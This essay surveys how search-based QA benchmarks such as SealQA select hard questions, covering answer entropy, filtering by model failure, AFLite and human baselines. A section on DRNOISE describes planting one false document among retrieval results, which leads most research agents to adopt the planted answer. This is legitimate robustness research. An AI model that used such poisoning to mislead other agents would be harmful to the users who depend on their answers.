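| The other eight pages | Share for the key | Share for the strongest wrong answer | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight correct | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Five correct, three agree on a wrong answer | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.95 |
| Three correct, five agree on a wrong answer | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
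| Three correct, five give different wrong answers | 0.3 | 0.1 | 2.41 |
| Eight agree on a wrong answer | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |

Entropy is zero in both the first row and the last because it measures only agreement. A filter that kept questions with high entropy would therefore discard those whose search results are unanimously wrong. A SealQA question that comes close to this case asks for the smallest cube that is the sum of two different positive cubes in two different ways. Most search results give 1729, which is the smallest number with that property but is not a cube. The correct answer is that no such cube exists, because by Fermat's Last Theorem a positive cube is never the sum of two positive cubes.

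Entropy is also highest in the fourth row, where the wrong answers are scattered. These results are probably less misleading than those in the third row, because the correct answer has more support than any other. The shares distinguish all of these cases, so entropy is best used as a supplement to them.

These measures also can't detect when a question has more than one right answer. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking for the capital of Georgia, which is Tbilisi for the country and Atlanta for the American state. If four pages name each city, the entropy is 1 bit. If the key is Tbilisi, the program also counts Atlanta as a wrong answer with a share of 0.4. The filter would then favour the question because it is ambiguous. The paper's other example, the location of the Colosseum, is less serious. Pages may answer Rome, Italy or Europe,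 which are all correct, but a program that doesn't group them will report high entropy.

Lee and colleagues test whether the answers contradict each other instead of counting them. A language model first generates possible answers, and a second model judges whether one answer in each pair implies the other, contradicts it or does neither. This would keep Rome and Italy from counting as conflicting answers. However, contradictions occur both between valid answers to an ambiguous question, such as Tbilisi and Atlanta, and between a correct answer and a common error. In the generated lists, a single false answer is easy to spot because it contradicts all the others. An error repeated on five web pages would look much more like the answer to a second valid reading of the question.

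Telling these cases apart requires examining the question as well as the answers. One prompt in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) has a model judge whether all the different answers could be correct at once, for example because the question is underspecified. The *Beam Model Technical Report* compares the answer key with a common alternative, and drops a question if a model prefers the alternative or judges that both answers, or neither, meet the question's conditions. A builder could apply the same check to the strongest wrong answer for every candidate question. However, a model misled by the search results could reject the valid questions the builder wants.

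Page-by-page extraction also fails when no single page contains the answer. For the Virginia Tech tuition question, the program might find no answer on any of the ten pages, even though one of them lists the rates. It would then give the answer key a share of zero, just as it would if every page were irrelevant. The method is therefore much better suited to simple factual questions than to the multi-step questions that make up most of SealQA.

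### Scores that builders already use

The procedure above is an illustration. A search of research papers and laboratories' model documentation found no benchmark builder who selects questions by these three numbers, although several use a related score or the same signal. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, the model documentation the search found, describes yes-or-no exclusion rules instead.

The closest measure is retrieval complexity, which Gabburo, Jedema and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Measuring Retrieval Complexity in Question Answering Systems*, partly to find harder questions in existing datasets. They start by observing that similar questions can differ greatly in how well search results answer them. For example, a page comparing the sizes of lions and tigers is easy to find, but hardly anyone has written about whether lions are bigger than freezers.

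The program retrieves documents, and a trained model estimates the probability that each one contains the correct answer. If the highest probability reaches a threshold, the program classes the question as answerable from a single document. A second score uses entropy to estimate how widely the relevant information is spread across the documents. A question counts as complex if no single document answers it and the second score is high enough. With results from Bing, these scores correlated strongly with question-answering performance and expert judgement on five of six benchmarks.

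This measure detects unhelpful search results but misses conflicts between them. In the worked example, three pages give the correct answer, so the program should class the question as answerable even though five other pages contradict them. However, the measure identifies questions that require information from several pages, which page-by-page extraction misses.

*PassiveQA* (2026) uses a conflict score to decide whether a system should answer a question. The score is the average dissimilarity between pairs of vectors, each representing the meaning of a retrieved passage. This avoids extracting answers, but it is a crude measure of disagreement. Two passages that differ only in a date will have very similar vectors, while two accurate passages on different aspects of a subject may have very different ones.

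Researchers can also estimate confusion without searching. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Question Difficulty Estimation for Large Language Models via Answer Plausibility Scoring*, had Llama 3.3 list up to 20 wrong answers to a question and rate the plausibility of each from 0 to 100. They adjusted the ratings so that famous names had no unfair advantage, converted them to proportions and calculated the entropy. They then divided the entropy by log₂ N, where N is the number of wrong answers, to get a score between 0 and 1. A high score means that many wrong answers are about equally plausible.

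Mozafari and colleagues tested this score by grouping questions according to how many of ten models answered them correctly, and correlating that number with each group's average difficulty score. On four datasets the rank correlation was between −0.62 and −0.96, compared with −0.31 to −0.51 for retrieval complexity. The comparison probably overstates the new score's advantage, because they report it at its best settings and the models seem to have answered without search, which puts a search-based measure like retrieval complexity at a disadvantage. Correlations between group averages are also much stronger than correlations for individual questions, and a filter has to decide about individual questions.

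*SATA-BENCH* (2025), a set of multiple-choice questions with several correct options, selects its questions using a "confusion score". The score measures how similar in meaning the correct and incorrect options are, and doesn't involve search. *SATA-BENCH* sorts the questions into ten bands by score and samples 50 to 300 from each. Sampling search questions this way would let a benchmark builder check whether accuracy falls as the results become more confusing, which is impossible if every question comes from the most confusing band.

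Some builders reject questions whose sources conflict. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) cleans up a test of short factual questions that models answer from memory. Its builders compared the original reference pages with what several models found by searching. They removed questions that were clearly ambiguous or had sources that gave more than one answer, which reduced the set from 1,218 to 1,117. They then removed questions with numerical answers if any source differed from the answer key by more than 5%, leaving 1,073. In a test of memory, conflicting sources only make the answer key doubtful. SealQA's builders could keep such questions because they had spent an hour on each one, partly to establish which source was right.

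### Planting a false answer

Questions that people select for their confusing search results may also be hard for other reasons, such as obscure subjects or long calculations. Open-web searches also don't reliably turn up some types of conflict, such as those involving outdated facts, so *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) added 100 curated examples to 508 from live searches.

*DRNOISE* (July 2026) avoids both problems by creating the confusion itself. A research agent attempts each of its 100 tasks twice. In the clean condition, the agent searches the BrowseComp-Plus documents and a set of invented business records from which it can work out the answer. In the noisy condition, the builders add one document that directly states a false answer. The question and the true evidence stay the same.

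In one task, an agent must identify the supplier that had a valid safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. The answer is Brindle Components. No document states this outright, but an agent can find it by combining a vendor directory, certificate records and shipment records, or by combining accounts-payable records with gate-arrival records. The false document is a short trade-publication review that names another company, Orison Fabrication, as the supplier that met both conditions.

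People wrote the tasks and their 1,750 documents. They also checked that each task had only one correct answer, that both sets of records led to that answer, and that the false document contradicted the records. These checks are demanding because, although a single late shipment rules out Orison, proving that Brindle is the only correct answer requires complete records for every possible supplier.

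The table gives averages over three runs. The last column shows how often the model gave the planted answer in the noisy condition, counting only tasks it solved in the clean condition.

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Noisy accuracy (%) | Switched to the planted answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3 | 26.0 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7 | 1.0 | 98.1 |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0 | 1.0 | 96.3 |
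| GPT-5.4 | 81.7 | 15.7 | 80.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0 | 5.7 | 61.3 |

Adding one document lowered the accuracy of the four stronger models by 66 to 88 percentage points. Qwen3-32B lost much less, but only because it could solve few of the tasks even without the document. A benchmark like SealQA cannot isolate the effect of misleading pages this way, because it has no version of the same question without them.

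The design also lets researchers change one feature of the confusing search results at a time. In a separate set of runs, when the false claim came from a trade publication, GPT-5.4 switched to the planted answer on 84% of the tasks it had solved. The rate was 83% when the claim came from an official audit report and 54% when it came from a hedged, anonymous forum post.

Further runs show that much of the effect comes from the contrast between direct and indirect evidence. Replacing one set of records with a report that stated the true answer directly raised GPT-5.4's accuracy in the noisy condition from 12% to 63%. When the model received all the records at once, without having to search, it scored 91% despite the false document. With search, it averaged 7.1 searches per task in the clean condition but only 4.5 in the noisy one. The large drops in the table therefore apply when the false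 answer is easy to find and the true one takes several steps. The results don't measure how often agents encounter that situation on the web.

The three numbers from the earlier procedure would help little here. No single record gives the correct answer, so the key's share would be zero. The only page with an answer would be the false one, so the entropy would also be zero, even though the documents contain everything needed to refute the claim.

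Other researchers have also created confusion artificially. Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *The Synthetic Web*, built miniature internets to study what happens when misleading information ranks high in the search results. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* took questions whose results contained the correct answer and did not conflict, and used GPT-4.1 mini to generate a plausible wrong answer for each. Planting generated answers could make paired tests like DRNoise much easier to produce, but a planted answer is certain to be false only if the answer key is correct and the question has no other correct answer.

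## Keeping the questions that models get wrong

Most builders keep questions that models get wrong, whether or not they have checked the search results. They have to decide which models to test, whether to let them search, how many attempts to allow, and how much failure is enough to keep a question.

Three benchmarks get their questions in different ways. People wrote the questions for Seal-0, the hardest part of SealQA. FACTS Parametric, the factual-recall part of *The FACTS Leaderboard*, takes its questions from what users want to know. *ARCH-B* (Parikh and García del Castillo y López, 2026) uses a program to generate questions that test whether models can recognise the same building in different pictures.

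| | Seal-0 | FACTS Parametric | ARCH-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter models | Five | Five, all open-weight | Four |
| Search during filtering | With and without | Without | Not part of the task |
| Rule for keeping a question | No correct answer in 10 to 15 attempts | No answer matches the silver label | At most two models correct |
| Questions in the final set | 111 | 2,104 | 354 |

Pham and colleagues filtered the SealQA questions with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, the mini versions of both, and Llama 4 Scout, an open-weight model that received Google results in its prompt. They also kept 143 questions that did not meet the Seal-0 standard but were still difficult. These and the Seal-0 questions make up the full set of 254, called Seal-Hard.

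Testing models both with and without search matters because search sometimes makes a model miss a question it could otherwise answer. DeepSeek-R1, which took no part in the filtering, scored 22.4% on Seal-Hard without search and 11.0% with it. A builder who tested models only with search would keep some questions that the models could answer from memory.

FACTS Parametric measures memory, so its filter models had no search tool. The builders started with questions of interest to many users, favoured less common topics, and used language models to remove questions without a single stable answer. Many of the remaining questions still look like search queries, such as "kevin abstract hometown". Gemini 2.5 Pro answered each question using search, which gave the builders a silver label and its source pages. They kept a question only if one of those pages was a Wikipedia article that supported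 the answer, since models have probably seen Wikipedia in training. The five filter models then attempted the questions that were left.

Three people checked each question that survived filtering against the web. They could correct the question, the answer or the link, and another annotator then approved or rejected the correction. Checking last saves money because people see only the remaining questions, but it also lets wrong silver labels build up among those questions before anyone checks them.

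*KMMMU* checked its questions before filtering and ran its four models roughly from weakest to strongest. The order shouldn't affect which questions survive, because any correct answer removes a question, but removing a question early avoids running the later models on it.

ARCH-B has a looser rule. Its program drew on 3.9 million images to make 200 questions of each of 11 types, such as choosing the photograph that matches a floor plan. For the wrong options, it picked the images that looked most like the correct one. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Pixtral Large and GPT-4.1 answered all 2,200 questions, and the 1,013 that at most two models got right were kept for review. Two researchers checked each one and rejected any with duplicate images, images of the wrong type, or no way for a person to work out the answer.

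| Filter models correct | Sent to review | Kept | Share kept | Other models' accuracy on the kept questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 147 | 33 | 22% | 28.7% |
| One | 256 | 77 | 30% | 41.4% |
| Two | 610 | 244 | 40% | 59.0% |

Models that took no part in the filtering also did worst on the questions that all four filter models had missed. This is good evidence that the filter found more than weaknesses specific to those four. But these questions were also the least likely to pass review, even though the program had built them the same way as the rest. Some may have been rejected to balance the final set, but a question that every model misses is clearly more likely to be defective.

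### How much failure is luck

Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can answer a question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next. Suppose that a model has a probability p of answering an item correctly and that its attempts are independent. The item then survives k attempts with this probability:

P(survival) = (1 − p)ᵏ

| Chance of success on each attempt (p) | Survives 1 attempt | Survives 4 attempts | Survives 12 attempts |
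|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 81% | 54% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 66% | 28% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 24% | 1.4% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 6% | 0.02% |

A single attempt removes few of the questions that a model can sometimes answer. Twelve attempts remove nearly all the questions it answers correctly 30% of the time, but leave more than a quarter of those it answers correctly 10% of the time. So a model that scores zero during filtering may still be able to answer some of the remaining questions.

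The problem is clearest when all the questions are equally hard. Suppose a filter model has a 50% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly and attempts each one once. It misses about 500, and the builder keeps those. The model's score on them is 0% because the builder kept only its mistakes. If the builder runs the same model on them again, it gets about 250 right, or about 50%, the same as on the original pool, so the filter has removed half the questions without making the test harder.

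Filtering works when the questions differ in difficulty. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of correctly answering each of 500 hard questions and a 90% chance for each of 500 easy ones. If we keep the questions it gets wrong in one attempt, about 450 hard questions and 50 easy ones remain, so it scores (450 × 0.1 + 50 × 0.9) / 500 = 18% on a rerun. If we keep only the questions it gets wrong in all four attempts, about 328 hard questions and almost no easy ones remain, and the rerun score falls to 10%.

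Statisticians call this rebound regression to the mean, and it seems to have happened with ARCH-B. During filtering, the four models gave 565 correct answers to the 354 questions in the final set (77 × 1 + 244 × 2). Three of these models also appear in the published results, where GPT-4.1 answered 276 questions correctly, Gemini 2.5 Pro 253 and Pixtral Large 116. Together, these three gave 645 correct answers, 80 more than all four gave during filtering. Changes in the prompts or image preparation could explain some of the increase, but one would expect an increase anyway after selecting questions based on a single answer from each model.

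The rebound can be much larger. *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (2026) re-examines a benchmark that compares AI agents' results with and without extra instructions called skills. The comparisons in which a skill appeared to do harm showed an average loss of 56 percentage points in the trials used to select them, but only 10 points in separate trials.

The remedy is to select questions with one set of attempts and measure performance with another. *Phantom Gains* (2026), a study of whether models really improve through self-training, selected problems using 8 attempts each and measured them again with 128 new ones. The average success rate rose only from 52% to 55%, probably because the study selected for problems of middling difficulty, where good and bad luck roughly cancel out. They would not cancel out under a filter that keeps only failures.

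As with ARC, filtering can remove multiple-choice questions that are too hard for the filter models, because a model can pick the right option by chance. Repeated attempts make this more likely. If a model picked at random each time, only about 3% of four-option questions would remain after 12 attempts. SealQA largely avoids this problem because its questions are not multiple-choice.

ARCH-B's looser threshold also helps. If four models guess independently, a question passes ARCH-B's rule 95% of the time, but would pass only 32% of the time if all four had to be wrong. But the looser threshold also lets more easy questions through. If each model has an 80% chance of answering correctly, a question passes 18% of the time, compared with 0.2% under the stricter rule.

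Builders can also reduce the effect of luck by selecting whole groups of questions. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) drew on a pool of 599 tasks in groups called "worlds". It ranked the larger worlds by three leading models' average scores on the 16 hardest tasks in each, and kept the ten lowest-scoring worlds for the benchmark. One unlucky result has little effect on an average over 16 tasks, although choosing the 16 hardest tasks reintroduces some luck.

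### Why extra filter models add less than expected

If a filter keeps only the questions that all five models get wrong, and each model answers half of 1,000 questions correctly, about 31 questions will remain if the models' failures are independent (1,000 × 0.5⁵). If the models all fail on the same questions, 500 will remain, and any one of the models would have been enough to select them. Real filters fall between these two cases because models tend to get the same questions wrong.

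*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, while random choices would match 33% of the time. This agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even when from different companies. In a larger collection of 349 models, it was also higher between models with the same underlying architecture.

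These figures show that models share misconceptions, but a benchmark builder also needs to know how often they fail on the same questions. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) gave three models 3,972 reading-comprehension questions without the passages and dropped every question that at least two answered correctly. All three were correct on 28.8% of the questions. If their successes had been independent, at least two would have been correct on 73% or more. The actual figure was 49.7%, so the models' successes and failures overlapped heavily, because some questions give away their answers to any capable model and others contain no clues.

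Models also make similar errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, while human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. Models have presumably learned from much of the same text, and in a test like SealQA they may also read the same misleading pages. Even repeated attempts by one model may add little information, because a model that always picks its most probable next word will give nearly the same answer every time.

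Still, filtering questions against one model doesn't ensure that other models will fail them. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) gave a model only the answer options from a judicial examination and discarded the questions whose answers it could guess. The model scored 20.4% on the remaining questions, which is below chance. GPT-5.6, which wasn't used in the filtering, scored 51.5% on the same questions, also from the options alone.

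A stronger filter model doesn't necessarily remove everything that a weaker one would. *DRBENCHER* (2026) describes a program that generates research questions and filters them with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. When the researchers repeated the filtering with Llama 4 Maverick, a weaker model, 78.8% of the original survivors (89 of about 113) passed again. The weaker model's filter therefore removed about one in five of the questions that the stronger one got wrong. Some of these removals may be due to luck, and the rest to differences in the models' abilities.

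The best filter models are capable but unrelated to the models being ranked. Filtering with the strongest models would remove more easy questions, but it would also put those models at a disadvantage in the final ranking.

### Removing predictable items with AFLite

When AFLite was developed, researchers usually trained a model on one part of a benchmark and tested it on another, so a model could do well by learning artefacts in the items. AFLite uses many simple classifiers, rather than a few strong models, to find and remove the items with the most predictable answers.

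Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, used it to filter sentences with a blank and two possible answers. Crowd workers wrote the sentences in pairs that differ by a word or two, which changes the answer. Other workers had judged about 53,000 of them valid. The automatic filtering then took five steps:

1. Train the language model RoBERTa on 6,000 of the items and set those aside. Use the trained model to turn each of the remaining 47,000 items into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content.
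2. Choose 10,000 items at random and train a simple linear classifier to predict their answers from the embeddings. Have the classifier predict the answers to all the other items. Do this 64 times, with a new random choice each time.
3. Give each item a score by dividing the number of correct predictions by the total number of predictions for it.
4. Remove the 500 items with the highest scores, but only those that score at least 0.75.
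5. Repeat from step 2 with the remaining items. Stop when fewer than 500 items qualify for removal or the set has shrunk to 10,000.

In the first round, each item is outside the training sample about 50 times out of 64. If the classifiers predict its answer correctly in 45 of those 50 cases, it scores 0.9 and is a candidate for removal. If they succeed in 30 cases, it scores 0.6 and stays.

In one removed pair, a monkey loved playing with balls but ignored some blocks because it found them "exciting" in one version and "dull" in the other. A classifier can answer by matching the positive word to the object the monkey liked. In a pair that AFLite kept, Robert woke at nine and Samuel at six, and the blank stands for the one who had less time to get ready for school. Matching positive and negative words doesn't help there. AFLite kept 12,282 items in all, about a third of them without their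 paired sentence, because it filters each sentence separately.

The repetition matters because each removal changes which patterns the classifiers can learn from the remaining items. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, tested this on SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs in which a model must judge whether one sentence follows from the other. RoBERTa scored 92.6% on the original data. Its score fell to 72.1% when one model removed the most predictable items in a single pass, and to 62.6% when full AFLite left the same number of items. Random removal lowered it only to 88.3%, so having less training data explains little of the drop. Human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%. Le Bras and colleagues suggest that AFLite removes some legitimately easy items as well as those with patterns that give away the answer.

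The original AFLite trains its classifiers on the same items it filters. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained the classifiers only on separate training data, then used them to remove predictable items from the test data. With most models, the first round removed more than half the test items. Both versions need thousands of items with a fixed set of possible answers, so AFLite is a poor fit for a few hundred open-ended questions like SealQA's.

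### Rules that use more than a wrong answer

A model's wrong answer doesn't show whether the question is worth asking. The *Beam Model Technical Report* selects training questions by comparing two models. It keeps a question if a strong model's success rate is at least 12.5 percentage points higher than a weak model's, or if the weak model never succeeds. According to the report, a question on which the weak model does better often has a plausible but incorrect answer key. The comparison can't catch an incorrect key that neither model matches, because it keeps every question the weak model never answers correctly.

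Other builders look at how the model reached its answer. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, built DeepHalluBench, a set of 100 tasks for agents that search the web and write reports. They ran two open-source agents, gpt-researcher and MiroThinker, on queries from three existing benchmarks and recorded every step. An automatic evaluator then gave each run a hallucination score:

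H = ¼ (H_G + H_N + H_I + H_P)

- H_G, for grounding, is the share of the agent's claims that it made up or attributed to the wrong source.
- H_N, for noise, measures how far the agent neglected the most relevant material it had found, from 0 to 1.
- H_I, for intent, adds the share of planned actions that strayed from the request to the share of the user's conditions that the agent never addressed.
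- H_P, for propagation, is the share of planned actions that relied on an earlier hallucination.

Suppose an agent makes 100 claims, of which 15 are invented and 5 cite the wrong source, so H_G is 0.20. Its noise score is 0.30. One of its 20 planned actions strays from the request, and the agent ignores one of five conditions, so H_I is 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25. Two of the 20 actions build on an earlier hallucination, so H_P is 0.10. The average of the four scores, H, is 0.21.

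Zhan and colleagues averaged H over the two agents and took the 25 highest-scoring queries from each source. They added 25 unanswerable queries, which they made by changing a detail, such as a date, in a solvable query and checked by hand.

This rule doesn't need an answer key, so it also works for open-ended reports. It can select a query that an agent answers correctly but with invented claims along the way, which a filter based on final answers would discard. But the ranking depends on the evaluator, which was right 95% of the time on one standard fact-checking test and 87% on another. Choosing the highest scores will favour queries on which the evaluator wrongly reports hallucinations, just as an ordinary filter favours questions with wrong answer keys. Intent can also affect the ranking more than the other components, because H_I is the sum of two shares and can reach 2. Zhan and colleagues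 use H only to select queries, and report the components separately when they compare agents.

*Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind and Google, combines model failure with human judgements about the question. It measures how reliably models handle elementary tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Five models tried each new question four times, and the question qualified if any of them made even one mistake.

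This filter is almost the reverse of Seal-0's. If every model has a 95% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the 20 attempts will fail (1 − 0.95²⁰). The filter therefore keeps many questions that models nearly always answer correctly, which suits a test of consistency.

Each question also had to meet three conditions. The task and the mistake had to be easy to explain. People had to be able to answer the question with common sense or perception, without expert knowledge. A leading model's failure had to seem absurd given its other abilities. These conditions exclude questions that depend on obscure facts or long calculations, which a model can get wrong without surprising anyone. They should also make errors in the answer key easier to spot, since an ordinary reader can check the answers.

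The process produced 321 initial questions, and the final benchmark has 544 prompts in 136 families of four related questions. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single attempt. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated attempts and all four versions of a question. The condition about absurd failures depends on what reviewers expected of models in mid-2026, so other reviewers, or the same ones a year later, might choose differently.

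## Finding out why the surviving questions are hard

Filtering lowers scores by removing most of the easy questions, which also changes the mix of question types in the test. Suppose a pool contains 700 simple look-ups, 200 multi-step questions and 100 rare-fact questions, and a model answers 95%, 50% and 30% of them correctly. It scores about 80% on the whole pool. If we keep only the questions it misses in one attempt, about 35 look-ups, 100 multi-step questions and 70 rare-fact questions remain. Multi-step and rare-fact questions now make up 83% of the set instead of 30%, and the model would score about 51% on a rerun.

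Models tend to share misconceptions, so a filter also collects questions with a tempting wrong answer. One SealQA question asks which two countries share the longest continuous border "by total length", and the listed answer is Kazakhstan and Russia. GPT-5 answered Canada and the United States, whose border is longer in total but has a separate section along Alaska. GPT-5 treated its answer as a settled fact and didn't search.

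SealQA's scores show how far such difficulty carries over to models outside the filter. Subtracting the results for Seal-0, which all five filter models failed, from those for the full Seal-Hard set gives these accuracies with search:

| Model | Seal-0 (%) | Other 143 questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (filter model) | 0 | 36 |
| o3 | 14 | 47 |
| GPT-5 | 43 | 80 |

GPT-4.1 scored zero on Seal-0 because the filter kept only questions it had failed. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 were not used in the filtering, and they also did much worse on Seal-0, so its questions are hard for more than the five models used to select them. But we can't tell from the gap whether a model failed to find the right page, misused it, or understood the question differently from the person who wrote it.

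### Supplying the correct document

A benchmark builder can see how much of the difficulty lies in finding the evidence by giving the evidence to the model. Pham and colleagues gave four models every Seal-Hard question, each with one document that supports the answer and no misleading ones.

| Model | No search (%) | With search (%) | Correct document only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0 | 20.5 | 48.0 |
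| o3-mini | 14.6 | 12.2 | 56.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19.3 | 15.4 | 49.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 5.9 | 5.9 | 33.5 |

GPT-4.1 answered 52 of the 254 questions correctly with search and 122 when given the document. If those 122 include the original 52, bad search results explain 70 of its 202 failures, or about a third. It got the other 132 wrong even with the document. By the same calculation, bad search results explain about half of o3-mini's failures. Retrieval therefore accounts for only part of the difficulty, and its share varies by model.

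Small differences in this table are weak evidence. Elsewhere in the paper, o3-mini improves slightly with search, from 12.6% to 14.2%. The DeepSeek-R1 row matches the paper's results for R1-0528, a later version of that model.

Some of the remaining failures are clearly reasoning errors. One question asks how many times an American team has won the ICPC World Finals, a university programming contest, since 1997. In its reasoning, o3 mentioned a win by MIT and tentatively arrived at one, which matches the answer key, but its final answer was zero.

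Other failures may come from the test itself. Some questions need more than one document. One asks how many offices Google has opened in three regions since January 2022, and its answer key comes from comparing a current Wikipedia page with an old one. Grading errors explain very few of the failures, because the model that graded the answers agreed with human judges on 98 of 100.

A builder can also record the search results and pages an agent retrieves. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence*, ran GPT-5.4 on 100 Seal-Hard questions with three commercial search services, allowing it at most ten steps per question. A second model, Kimi K2.6, judged whether each search result or opened page was enough to establish the reference answer. One of the researchers checked 180 of these judgements and agreed with 94% of the clear cases.

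| Search service | Questions with supporting evidence in view | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Brave | 33 | 25 |
| Tavily | 24 | 25 |
| Firecrawl | 19 | 26 |

With every service, at least 67 of the 100 questions had no single result or page that supported the answer key, so finding evidence was the larger obstacle for this agent. The services' scores hardly reflect the differences in the evidence they returned. With Firecrawl, at least seven correct answers had no single page that supported them. GPT-5.4 may have remembered those answers or pieced them together from several pages. The judge checked one page at a time, so it would have missed such combined evidence.

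Rating the tasks takes less work. *From Intent to Evidence* (2026) uses a rubric to rate how hard each task is to search for and to reason about, then gives research agents separate search and reasoning scores. Perplexity's agent had the best search score in its group (12.9%) and Grok's had the best reasoning score (21.6%). These ratings can show where an agent is weak, but they depend on the rubric's definition of difficulty, which supplying the document tests directly.

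### When search results do harm

With search, GPT-4.1 correctly answered 32 of the 144 questions labelled conflicting (22.2%) and 20 of the 110 labelled unhelpful (18.2%). Pham and colleagues conclude that unhelpful results do more harm than conflicting ones. Five more correct answers in the unhelpful group would have reversed the difference for GPT-4.1, but 18 of the 19 models tested with search did better on the conflicting group.

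However, all 17 models tested without search also did better on that group. The questions labelled unhelpful appear to be harder even without search, so comparing how much search changes the score within each group is more informative. For GPT-4.1, search added 6.9 percentage points on conflicting questions and 3.7 on unhelpful ones. For GPT-5, it added about 26 points on both, which doesn't suggest that either kind of result is worse.

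The clearest case of search doing harm is DeepSeek-R1, whose accuracy on Seal-Hard fell from 22.4% to 11.0% when a program pasted Google results into its prompt. Nearly all the losses were on questions it could have answered from memory. Its accuracy fell from 32.9% to 15.2% on questions whose answers never change, but rose from 0% to 5.4% on questions about 2025. With the same method, Qwen3-235B's accuracy rose from 4.3% to 11.4%, perhaps because it had few correct answers to lose.

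The way a model searches also affects its score. GPT-4.1 scored 15.0% without search, 14.6% with search results pasted in, and 20.5% with ChatGPT's own search tool. Part of what looks like weak reasoning may therefore be due to a poor way of supplying the results.

LongSeal shows the effect of adding more hard negatives. These are the accuracies when the correct document came first:

| Model | 12 hard negatives (%) | 20 (%) | 30 (%) |
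|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 32.7 | 29.9 | 29.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 24.0 | 6.3 | 3.9 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 10.2 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

GPT-4o mini lost most of its accuracy, while GPT-4.1 mini lost only about three points. The position of the correct document made little difference, although earlier research found that models tended to overlook material in the middle of long prompts. The average prompt also grew from about 28,000 to 70,000 tokens, which may explain part of the decline.

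Agents that choose what to read seem to cope better with extra pages. In *Web$hell*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) stored 50 to 400 irrelevant pages where an agent could search them, rather than in its prompt, and accuracy on SealQA stayed largely stable. This isn't a direct test of LongSeal's result, because the model was much newer (GPT-5.6 Luna) and the extra pages were unrelated to the questions, unlike LongSeal's hard negatives.

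### Five researchers and fifty questions

If people can answer the questions, the models' failures are more likely to reflect a lack of ability. Pham and colleagues gave 50 Seal-Hard questions to five graduate-level researchers who hadn't helped write them. The researchers had up to 15 minutes per question and could search Google freely. Afterwards they received five web pages for each question, one with the correct answer and four with conflicting or misleading information.

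| | Open search (%) | Five supplied pages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the five people | 38.8 | 50.4 |
| Best person | 64.0 | 72.0 |

On the same 50 questions, the best model tested, o3, scored 28.0%, below the human average. GPT-4.1 scored 6.0%, far below its 20.5% on the full set, which suggests that these questions were harder than usual.

One reading is that the questions are hard, since many of them require tedious work. For instance, one asks which player has had the most different baseball cards sell for more than a million dollars. Answering it means filtering a table of sales, removing repeat sales and counting the cards for each player. People make mistakes at such work, especially under time pressure. About 53% of the answers came within five minutes, and 53% of those were correct. That is well above the overall average, so the slower answers must have been correct less often.

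The other possible explanation is that some questions are unclear. Half the answers were still wrong when the correct page was one of only five, and when people were seeing the question for the second time. The question about Google's offices shows how a question can be unclear. Its answer key gives 11, the net change from 23 offices in January 2022 to 34 now. If Google also closed any offices in that time, it must have opened more than 11, so someone who carefully counted the openings could reach a different answer and be marked wrong.

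The best-scoring person matched the answer key on 36 of the 50 questions using the supplied pages, so at most 14 questions (28%) had an answer in the key that nobody could reach from those pages. More than 28% of the questions could be unclear, because a person may match the key by happening to choose the writer's interpretation.

A builder needs the individual answers to separate the two readings, because the published averages can't distinguish them. If people give scattered wrong answers and accept the key once they see the explanation, the question is probably just hard. If several people independently give the same alternative and still defend it after reading the explanation, the wording or the key needs checking. Each reading is probably true of some questions, and the sample questions include examples of both.

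### Whether more reasoning helps

OpenAI's reasoning models have settings for how much reasoning they do before they answer. Pham and colleagues found no reliable gain from higher settings and suggested that longer reasoning over noisy results might entangle a model in misleading evidence. Converting their Seal-0 percentages into numbers of questions shows how little the comparison rests on:

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
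|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 2 of 111 | 3 | 2 |
| o4-mini | 7 of 111 | 6 | 5 |
| o3 | 13 of 111 | 19 | 16 |

o4-mini's score falls by one question at each step, which could easily be luck, because its success on a question varies between attempts. At medium effort, it answered 6 questions correctly in the comparison above, but 18 in another experiment that gave it five tries at each question and counted any success. The effort results are therefore compatible with extra reasoning helping modestly, making no difference, or doing some harm.

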